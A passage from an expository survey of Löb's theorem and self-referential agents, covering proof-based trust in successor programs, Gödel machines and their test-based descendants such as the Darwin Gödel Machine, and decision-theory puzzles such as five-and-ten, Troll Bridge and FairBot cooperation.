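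Fallenstein and Kumar work with two copies of the logic, an outer HOL in which they prove theorems and an inner HOL that they describe within it. Kumar and others had already shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all of its models, but that did not guarantee that a formula means the same thing inside and outside. The new software builds a model in which each outer object has its own distinct counterpart. It then proves, starting from the smallest parts of a formula, that the inner and outer meanings match. This took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. The software can prove "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ" for almost any φ that the user supplies, even a false one.

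Gödel's second incompleteness theorem means that outer HOL needs a further assumption to trust inner HOL's proofs. The assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. Inner HOL can't use this assumption, so the trust extends down only one level. With n + 1 such cardinals, outer HOL can trust proofs that assume n of them, which gives the same descending hierarchy as before, with cardinals in place of theories.

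Model polymorphism turns the number of cardinals into a variable. Let LCA(t) be the assumption that there are t of these cardinals, one inside another, and let Safe(t, v) mean that the system v, along with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Fallenstein and Kumar prove that for every v,

if inner HOL proves "for all t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v)", then for all t, LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).

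Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If updates are not allowed to change the replacement mechanism, one level of trust is enough. The system checks that this part of the code is unchanged and requires a proof that the rest is safe. Letting updates change the mechanism is harder. Suppose the first version, v₀, installs an update v only if it comes with a proof that for all t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v). To show that v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates, we need every v it might install to be safe for t updates. The theorem gives us this if we assume LCA(t + 1), since trusting v uses up one cardinal and installing it uses up one update. So for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v₀), provided v₀ behaves safely before its first update. This is the same statement that v₀ requires of its updates.

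The people who verify v₀ still have to believe LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this is true in some models if there is a Mahlo cardinal, which is a much stronger assumption than the existence of a single inaccessible cardinal. Set theorists often make such assumptions, but it is odd for the safety of a file to depend on one. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the reflection principle and left the self-modifying system for later work.

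Milawa, an earlier theorem prover, can replace its entire proof checker, given a proof that the old checker could have proved everything the new one can. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped to require only that whatever the new checker accepts is true, so that an update could add real logical strength. More recently, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring programs that can inspect and modify themselves to supply a proof with each modification. Amin thinks advances in program verification and large language models make this idea worth revisiting.

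*Vingean Reflection* describes two further tests for such agents. A logical agent with a strict safety requirement may want to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will be safe in the future. Herreshoff's agents avoid this only by rewriting themselves to use the next theory, which they would have to do every time they examined their own code. An agent with model polymorphism can leave its code alone. Yudkowsky argued that it passes the test only on a technicality, because it trusts its future self only for being later in time, and so the passage of time brings about the change that Herreshoff's agents make by rewriting themselves.

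The other test is whether an agent can imitate a copy of itself. The agent faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy, in the same situation, take action a. It can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, so it would be convenient to do a as well. Model polymorphism doesn't allow this, because it covers a copy's later decisions and not the one the agent faces now. One commenter thought this was correct, arguing that if an agent accepted that a must be safe because it was about to do a, someone could get it to do anything by telling it that it was about to do it. The post then added the condition that the copy had reached its decision independently. Under that condition the objection no longer applies, and the agent's refusal to imitate looks like a real limitation.

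### Assertible sentences and modest beliefs

Weaver's 2013 paper offers a different remedy, which is to add a predicate, "is assertible", meant for sentences that we have a perfect rational justification for asserting. The main axiom, which Weaver calls capture, is that if φ, then φ is assertible. The converse is not an axiom. Other axioms let the predicate pass through the logical connectives. For example, if φ(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible. The last axiom is that all the others are assertible.

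The resulting system, W, proves that all of its own theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and each proof step preserves assertibility. W also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It can prove that for every n there is a proof that n does not code a contradiction in W. Each instance is therefore assertible, and so is the general statement. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because W can't infer "W is consistent" from "W's consistency is assertible".

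W can express a sentence similar to the liar. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by capture, and also not assertible, so W proves ¬L. In ordinary logic, ¬L would imply that L is assertible. But ¬L is also assertible by capture, so a contradiction would be assertible. Weaver therefore uses intuitionistic logic for sentences with the new predicate. In this logic, showing that a sentence can't be false doesn't prove it, so W can't derive that L is assertible.

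Weaver proves that if the arithmetic underlying W is sound, W never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, so designers can safely let an agent do b whenever W proves that Safe(b) is assertible. This rule handles the cases that defeated the simpler one. If an assistant reports a proof of A, then A is assertible. If the agent proves "A, or A is provable", then A is assertible either way. If the agent proves that every φ(n) is provable, then "φ(n) holds for every n" is assertible, even though W may not prove that statement itself.

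The system is less useful to an agent that wants to build a successor. If the successor acts whenever W proves that Safe(b) is assertible, the parent can infer only that "Safe(b) is assertible" is assertible, which is one layer more than its own rule accepts. If the rule accepted any number of layers, the parent would again have to know the number in advance.

Ahrenbach looks for a logic of knowledge and belief in which one can't derive Löb's theorem. The theorem needs the condition that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it, and Ahrenbach's two logics drop this condition. The first replaces it with the axiom that no agent believes φ while believing that it doesn't know φ. The second uses the weaker axiom that no agent believes φ while knowing that it doesn't know φ. Both logics keep the axioms that whatever an agent knows is true and that an agent believes whatever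 it knows, as well as the rule that an agent knows every theorem of the logic.

That is still too much for a reflective agent. Let ν be equivalent to "the agent does not know ν". If the agent knew ν, then ν would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent doesn't know ν, which is what ν states. This proves ν, so by the rule about theorems the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a version of this paradox in 1960. It doesn't use Löb's theorem or the condition that Ahrenbach dropped. Ahrenbach criticizes the standard logics because they can't handle self-referential sentences, but both of the new logics become inconsistent when we add such sentences. The argument depends on the axiom that knowledge is true, so it doesn't apply to belief alone.

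### Proving that a proof will exist

The most recent proposal started from a puzzle that the forum user cousin_it posed in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone asks a program whether it would like some chocolate, or shows it another program's source code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. A program wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those accept, and so on. The goal is to write a winner that accepts as many other winners as possible.

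A program that accepts only exact copies of itself wins, but it rejects a copy with one extra comment in the code. A program that accepts Y when PA proves that Y is a winner also wins, but it rejects itself. Suppose instead that X accepts Y when PA proves the sentence P, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This X accepts every program, including those that refuse chocolate. If PA proves P, then X accepts Y, so X can be a winner only if Y is, which is what P states. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □P → P for every Y. By Löb's theorem, it therefore also proves P for every Y.

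The post's solution is to count steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts chocolate, and it accepts a program Y when PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X can't lose in one step. Since PA is sound, the programs X accepts can't either, so X can't lose in two steps, and so on. X accepts itself, because PA can easily prove that X doesn't lose in fewer steps than X. The number of steps plays much the same role as κ does in Fallenstein's theory.

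Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, found another solution without a counter, and credits the idea to a forum comment from 13 years earlier. The natural definition is that X is good if every chain of successors that starts with X consists of programs that take the chocolate. Let Bot take the chocolate and accept Y exactly when □good(Y). To accept itself, Bot would need a proof in T of good(Bot), which amounts to this:

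for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).

If Y refuses chocolate, T refutes good(Y), so this becomes □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if T is inconsistent. Payor attributes the problem to Bot needing one proof of fixed length to show that all future proofs, of any length, can be trusted. It would be enough to prove that a proof of safety will exist for each new successor when it comes along.

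Payor therefore changes the definition. Using the diagonal lemma, let good* be a property such that good*(X) is equivalent to

X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □good*(Y).

The new program, Bot*, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □good*(Y), so it accepts itself if T proves good*(Bot*). That formula expands to "Bot* takes the chocolate, and for every Y, if □good*(Y), then □good*(Y)", which T proves trivially.

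If T is sound, Bot* also wins. T proves good*(Bot*), so good*(Bot*) is true. In any chain of successors starting with Bot*, Bot* accepts the next program, so T proves that this program is good*, and by soundness it is. The program therefore takes the chocolate, and the same argument applies to the one after it. We assume that T is sound only when we reason about Bot* from outside, and Bot* itself doesn't have to prove it.

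Bot* accepts every program that the original Bot accepts. To prove this, let C be the sentence "for every X, if □good(X), then □good*(X)". By Löb's theorem, it is enough to derive C from □C. Suppose that □C holds and that T proves good(X). Then T proves that X takes the chocolate and that whenever X accepts some Y, there is a proof of good(Y). T proves the second claim by combining the proof of good(X) with a check that X accepted Y, which T can verify for programs that answer yes and halt. By □C, T can replace "there is a proof of good(Y)" with "there is a proof of good*(Y)". So T proves good*(X), which establishes C. Using C, T also proves good*(Bot), so Bot* accepts Bot as a successor even though Bot doesn't accept itself.

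Löb's theorem implies that all properties satisfying the definition of good* are provably equivalent. A reader had worried that two agents who chose different properties wouldn't trust each other, but withdrew the objection because of this equivalence.

Payor also describes a program that Bot* wrongly rejects. The program takes the chocolate and accepts Y when T proves that a proof of good*(Y) exists, that is, when □□good*(Y). If T is sound, this program is as safe as Bot*. But Bot* accepts it only if T proves that □□good*(Y) implies □good*(Y) for every Y. For a Y that refuses chocolate, this implication is □□⊥ → □⊥, and by Löb's theorem T would prove □⊥, which is false if T is consistent.

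Bot* meets one of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four requirements, indefinite tiling, because every generation can use the same rule and the same T. It lacks reflective trust because, if it knows only that a proof of good*(Y) exists, it still has to find the proof. It lacks naturalistic trust for the same reason. If another program reports that it has proved good*(Y), Bot* still has to find a proof itself, although it can hand control to that program. Bot* can't have coherent quantified belief because T is an ordinary theory, to which Weaver's impossibility proof applies. Payor calls the result brittle and would like the extra box to follow from a general theory of trust instead of being added by hand. When one reader suggested requiring only a high probability that each successor is safe, Payor replied that we would then need a reason to trust the probabilities. According to Demski and colleagues,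 Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block probabilistic agents, but he didn't show that any such agents tile.

Payor's method also depends on the kind of goal. Every program in the chain has to take chocolate, so a failure always shows up after finitely many steps. Suppose instead that some program in the chain has to press a button once, and call a program good* if it presses the button or hands over to a program that T proves to be good*. A program that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself is good* exactly when T proves that it is good*. "The program is good*" is then a Henkin sentence, so T proves it even though the button is never pressed.

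## Self-rewriting machines, from required proof to measured performance

Payor's Bot* judges successors that someone else has written, while a Gödel machine also writes its own. This program may rewrite any part of itself once it proves that the rewrite raises its expected utility, meaning the average total reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presented the design ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle.

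### How the Gödel machine rewrites itself

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment, for example by some ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The proofs use a formal theory, A, whose axioms describe the hardware, the costs and rewards, what the designers know about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. The axioms are themselves part of that code, but this isn't circular, because a program can contain a full description of itself. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of a "target theorem":

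switching to the new program at time t has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.

When it finds one, the machine waits until t and hands control to the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher.

Schmidhuber's searcher runs programs that write proofs, instead of trying all proofs in order of length, which would take time exponential in the length of the proof. The programs use instructions that can only add correct lines. Each program w has a probability P(w), which is smaller for longer programs. In round i, every program with P(w) ≥ 2^−i runs for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. If w needs f steps to write the proof, the search takes roughly f/P(w) steps. The factor 1/P(w) doesn't depend on how hard the theorem is, but it can be enormous. With 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions has probability 10^−20, so the search could take about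 10^20 times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber replies that the machine may later find a rewrite that speeds up its searcher.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that if A is consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another. The machine therefore doesn't settle for the first small improvement it finds. The proof relies on the fact that the unchanged code would keep searching, so its expected utility already includes every rewrite it would make later. Suppose a rewrite would double the machine's speed but delete the searcher just before it found something much better. Leaving the code alone is then worth more, so the target theorem for that rewrite is false.

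The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it compares a rewrite only with what this particular searcher would find and doesn't imply that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, and adds that people can't do much in such cases either. If a target theorem comes down to a finite calculation, it is enough for A to be consistent, because A could refute a false theorem by doing the calculation and so can't also prove it. But for a machine with no fixed lifetime, the argument needs A to be sound, since a consistent theory can prove falsehoods, as Herreshoff's theories do.

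### Where the machine would have to trust itself

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) analyzed a simplified relative of the Gödel machine. They wanted an agent that treats its future versions as part of the environment, so that changing its own code is a choice like any other. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if the component supplies a valid proof in T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default.

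Suppose the suggestion is to become a new agent of the same design, with its own default. The proof has three parts:

1. The expected utility of the change is whatever the new agent will achieve.
2. If the new agent always took its default action, it would do at least as well as the old default.
3. The new agent will do at least as well as its own default.

Lines 1 and 2 concern the environment, and we can assume that T proves them. Line 3 holds because the new agent departs from its default only when it has proved that doing so is no worse. To prove line 3 this way, T needs the soundness schema for the new agent's theory. If that theory is T itself, then by Löb's theorem T proves that every action is at least as good as the new default, and the agent can justify anything, as in the register example.

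This form of self-trust also brings back the procrastination paradox. If the default is to press the button, an agent with the schema for its own theory can prove at every step that waiting is just as good. An agent using ordinary set theory can't prove this, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how set theory solves the procrastination paradox.

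They also found a partial solution for agents that value later rewards less and less. It uses the consistency waterfall, which works for any claim that, if false, would visibly fail after finitely many steps. The claim that an action's total discounted reward is at least as high as the default's is of this kind. If the action's total fell short, the shortfall would show after finitely many steps, even assuming the largest possible reward from then on. Each agent in an endless sequence can therefore approve the next, but only if the far future counts for almost nothing.

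In this framework, a Gödel machine is an agent whose default is to remain a Gödel machine. It can't prove that a rewritten version that keeps the theory A will accept only true target theorems. One target theorem also covers all the later rewrites that a rewrite leads to, which Schmidhuber presents as a strength of the design. But to prove such a theorem by general reasoning, the machine would have to trust its own later proofs.

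A second problem arises when the machine compares an action with leaving its code unchanged. The machine can't rule out that A is inconsistent. If A were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove any action strictly better than leaving its code unchanged.

This argument does not apply to one of Schmidhuber's examples. Suppose pressing a lever earns the maximum reward at every step, but the initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A rewrite that starts pressing the lever now will earn the maximum from then on, while the unchanged machine will miss at least the next reward, whatever it proves afterward. So the machine can prove that the rewrite is better without establishing whether A is consistent. Few interesting problems have a best policy this easy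 to recognize.

### Tests in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool may help an agent in one setup and hinder it in another. Their system, the DGM, keeps an archive of coding agents. Each agent is a Python program that directs a language model to solve programming tasks. Because the program is code, the agent can edit it, but the language model stays fixed.

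In each of 80 rounds, the DGM picks an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The modified agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks in changing existing Python projects, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included tools for editing a few lines instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a language model choose the best. The gains on SWE-bench carried over when the agents used a newer language model, with the original agent scoring 19.0% and the best one 59.5%.

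Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected them. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks the DGM used to select it, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favors agents that scored well by chance, so test results can overstate an improvement in a way that a sound proof can't.

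The DGM can't change its own rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, make the modification procedure editable too, which is closer to Schmidhuber's original idea.

The DGM assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper that Schmidhuber coauthored, found this assumption unreliable. The scores that guide the DGM and a similar system, SICA, had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with long-term self-improvement. Their own system, the HGM, scores an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the number of tests the whole clade has passed divided by the number it has taken. Suppose one agent passes 4 tests out of 10 and its two offspring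 pass 7 and 8. Its clade score is 19 out of 30, or 63%. If another agent passes 6 out of 10 and its two offspring pass 3 each, its clade score is 40%. The HGM is more likely to build on the first agent, even though the second has the higher score of its own. Clade scores had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with long-term self-improvement.

The HGM reached 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified, while the DGM and SICA reached 50% and 53.33%, not necessarily in that order. SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. The HGM's lead was small, but it needed 2.38 times less computing time.

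Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew each clade's true prospects could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the agent's fixed budget and that each modification uses one unit of it. Schmidhuber's machine, by contrast, has only one life, and its proof search takes time it could use to earn rewards. The theorem also takes the true prospects as given, so it doesn't address how an agent could come to trust its successors.

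Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that even the most sophisticated of these systems depend on human-designed benchmarks, and that most self-improvement loops level off quickly.

### What a gate can guarantee

Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate on updates accepts exactly the improvements. They also prove that no program can meet the weaker requirement of picking one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. For any such program, they construct a list whose first entry runs the program and fails if chosen but works if not, while every other entry is the unimproved agent. Random gates don't help either. If a random gate always halts and is right with probability at least 2/3, a deterministic gate can go through all its possible coin flips and take the majority answer, and the first result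 already rules out that deterministic gate.

A self-rewriting machine that accepts only updates it can prove are improvements, such as the Gödel machine, never accepts a bad update if its axioms are sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones. If every improvement had a proof, a program could list them all by searching through proofs. No program can list them all, because the old agent may fail by running forever, and no program can detect every such case.

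These limits disappear if the gate evaluates agents only by what they do within a fixed time and considers a fixed number of proposals, because it can then run every candidate and compare the results. But the guarantee covers only the behavior it measures. Suppose an agent answers all of 10 tasks correctly, but too slowly to count. Each update makes it answer one more task quickly enough but another one wrongly. After five updates, its measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues built this example for a proof, and suggest periodically repeating the tests with a longer time limit.

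A time limit doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle in the same way, because running a successor for as long as its behavior matters means doing its work in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out. The two results also concern different failures. Moser and colleagues' theorems don't require a gate to certify itself. Under Löb's theorem, a gate can be sound but can't prove that it is, so it can't approve a successor on the ground that the successor uses the same gate.

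### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Researchers argued about this in the comments on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a forum post that cited MIRI's work on probability and logic as an example of a discovery that could have come decades earlier. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on program verification, thought MIRI had not shown that the obstacle would arise in any concrete system. People predict their own behavior reasonably well without formal proofs, and programmers routinely prove things about particular programs, although no method works for all of them. An AI could choose modifications that are easy to analyze, or require a safety proof for every modification. Requiring proofs would exclude some safe changes that have none, but Steinhardt didn't consider that a serious restriction.

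Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from requiring a proof for each change, and that the problem was trust in general reasoning, not changes that are safe but can't be proved safe. Nobody can check in detail how the millionth AI in a line will work, so one would have to argue that each AI builds only safe successors because of how its predecessor built it, and Löb's theorem blocks that argument.

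Another commenter described a robot that bakes cakes next to a button that kills a puppy, with a safety module that vetoes dangerous plans. The module could let the robot replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one if it only had to show that the new program is no more dangerous than the old. It would be enough to prove that both routines return the same lists and that the faster one doesn't disrupt the timing of anything else. The obstacle becomes serious when the change affects how later versions judge safety.

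Fallenstein also argued that ordinary human reasoning couldn't give enough confidence for billions of changes. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious error, a billion changes would introduce about a thousand errors. For a 99% chance of no errors, the risk per change would have to be about one in 100 billion. If a program passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so reaching that level by testing would take about 300 billion flawless tests for each change. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone when errors are permanent. It is weaker when a system can discover an error and return to an earlier version, as the DGM can. Proofs don't remove all the risk either, because their assumptions about the world may be wrong. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool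 for reasoning about the physical environment, though a natural one for reasoning about code.

Steinhardt agreed with Fallenstein's summary of their main disagreement. Steinhardt thought that some way of reasoning closer to human thought than to formal logic probably avoids Löb's theorem and is still safe enough for self-modification. Fallenstein thought this possible but unlikely, and doubted that AI researchers would find such a method by accident. Christiano took a position between them. He argued that no existing formal framework captures the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and that this was worth understanding whether or not the obstacle was fundamental.

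In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, asked four of its advisers and eight outside experts to assess MIRI's recent papers (Soares, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, 2016). *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three assessments of Fallenstein and Kumar's work on HOL. The outside expert called the work "an important milestone" toward analyzing systems with some understanding of themselves, and recommended a case study on a specific piece of software as the next step.

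The two advisers also thought well of the work but doubted that the problem was real. One expected future AI to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helps. This adviser thought that if AI did rely on proofs, there would be easier solutions, such as allowing a large but finite number of generations, or letting the AI improve only certain components while keeping simple guarantees about each. The other saw room for legitimate disagreement and rated the work about as promising as other AI safety research. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), its advisers agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

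The DGM and the HGM support the advisers' expectation that self-improving systems would rely on tests. They don't show whether tests are enough, since the DGM made only 80 changes per run, in isolated environments under human supervision. The more optimistic adviser also thought that an agent would probably avoid the problem altogether if it used probabilities and judged its own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. Using probabilities is not enough by itself. Fallenstein and Soares report that an early probabilistic system, which Christiano and others designed to get around the Löbian obstacle, procrastinates in almost the same way as the proof-based systems.

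## Agents that prove things about their own choices and each other's

Löb's theorem can affect an agent even if it never builds a successor. If the agent knows its own source code, its next action is a mathematical fact, and it may prove something about its choice before making it. Such proofs can lead an agent to reject the better of two options for no good reason. They can also let two programs cooperate in a game where standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

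### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describe an agent that has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It cares only about money. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. The agent has its own source code and that of its environment, which simply sets U equal to A. It spends a long time searching for proofs in PA of sentences of the form

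(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

If the search is long enough, it succeeds and the agent takes $5, even though $10 is more. Let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". PA can prove □P → P as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent finds this proof, or another one with x greater than y, and takes $5.
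3. So A = 5 and U = 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A = 10 is false, and an implication with a false premise is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So P is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes $5. (Because the search has a time limit, the argument strictly needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch later supplied.)

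Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The sentence PA proved, "If the agent takes $10, it gets nothing", is true, but only because the agent doesn't take $10. The agent's mistake is treating the sentence as information about what would happen if it took the $10.

The agent in this example treats the two options differently, since it takes $10 by default. We could instead have it search for proofs about what each option yields, shortest first, and take the better option. This agent takes $10, because the proof that taking $10 yields $10 is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the environment is harder to predict. If we replace the environment with a complicated program that provably does the same thing, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

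An agent that uses ordinary probability calculates an option's expected payoff from probabilities conditional on taking that option. If the agent is certain that it won't take the option, these probabilities are undefined, because calculating them means dividing zero by zero.

People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may have a strange idea of what would have to be true for them to take the $5, such as "I'd have to be blind". This does no harm, because they were right to reject the $5 anyway. The formal agent, however, is taking the $5, and its absurd prediction about the $10 keeps it from switching.

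### Ways to keep an agent from knowing its choice

One remedy is the chicken rule, under which the agent, before comparing its options, looks for a proof that it won't take some option and immediately takes that option if it finds one. Suppose PA proved that taking $10 yields nothing. PA also proves that taking $10 yields $10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take $10. The agent would then take $10. PA would prove this too, because it proves the output of any program that halts, and so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove that taking $10 yields nothing, and the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes $10. The agent can't predict this itself, because the prediction relies on the assumption that PA is consistent.

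Another suggestion is that a real agent is never certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for that case. The small chance of failure can also mislead the agent about its options. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would probably do many other harmful things, so going right looks terrible, but this shouldn't be the agent's only reason for going left.

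The agent could also occasionally choose an option at random and learn from what happens. This is called epsilon-exploration, where epsilon is the small probability of a random choice. It works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore, because otherwise it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. One way to implement it is to have the agent choose a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take, which is similar to the chicken rule.

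The agent learns from exploration what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it acts the same way as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. A random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or would dismiss it as an anomaly. The agent could learn from such thefts that stealing is worthwhile, but if it stole as a policy, it would never get the job.

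### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a harder problem, known as Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for not crossing. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets -10. In the simplest version, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

The agent takes the option with the highest payoff it can prove. It can easily prove that not crossing yields 0, so it crosses only if it proves that crossing yields 10. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument works in PA.

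1. Suppose PA proves Q and the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10.
3. So PA proves that crossing yields both −10 and 10, which means it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But the agent does cross, and PA can verify this by running its program. So PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true.

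By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q, and the agent stays off the bridge. The chicken rule doesn't help. If the agent crossed because PA had proved that it wouldn't, PA would again be inconsistent and the troll would destroy the bridge.

This agent acts only on proofs and can't prove that PA is consistent, so it is reasonable for it not to cross. Its reasoning is harder to defend, because it is certain that crossing would end in disaster when it should be unsure, and it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

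A defender of the agent can reply that Q is true. Anyone who saw such an agent cross could correctly infer that PA was inconsistent. But an observer's correct inference from an action may be a poor guide for the agent choosing it. Suppose a chess player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player would be wrong to reason that only poor players put their queens in danger, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. The player has to judge the move before anyone can infer anything about the player from it.

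The case against the agent is stronger when it can weigh risks. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. It again follows the chicken rule: if it gives an option probability 0, it takes that option. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected payoff, and it stays off the bridge if the two tie. The troll now destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0.

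Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses. It can't have expected to gain, so it must have assigned probability 0 to crossing, in which case the troll destroys the bridge and crossing does yield −10. This argument can be made within PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent believes this and never crosses, though crossing for an ordinary reason would have yielded 10. The argument also works if a destroyed bridge yields −0.000001 instead of −10, so the agent isn't weighing a small chance of disaster against a likely gain.

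Random exploration doesn't solve this problem either, because the troll can count crossing at random as a bad reason. An agent that uses a logical inductor, a market-like method for assigning probabilities to unproved sentences, may cross safely many times and get 10 each time, but it stops crossing once it finds the Löbian proof. The argument may fail if the agent gives less than full weight to proofs, but this remedy is unsatisfying because improving the agent's beliefs by bringing them closer to logic would then make its decisions worse.

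A program that learns only from rewards does better if it starts out expecting a good result, because it crosses the first time, gets 10 and keeps crossing. The problem is specific to agents that reason logically about themselves. They need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but that rule stops them from crossing the bridge.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent makes P true by acting on a proof of it. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski points out that designers can use the same effect to bring about something good. If they build an agent so that a proof of some desirable sentence would make that sentence true, and PA can prove this from the agent's code, then by Löb's theorem the sentence is true.

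The main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory when the game is played once. Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing.

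An early solution was a program, often called CliqueBot, that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs by even a single comment. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) studies programs that use proofs to decide whether to cooperate. The simplest is FairBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

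FairBot cooperates when it plays against itself, although mutual defection also seems consistent with its definition. Let F be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, if PA proves F, then F is true. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves F, and FairBot therefore cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues also give a proof that doesn't depend on the two programs being identical. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

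1. □A → B and □B → A, by the definitions of the two programs.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both gives a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

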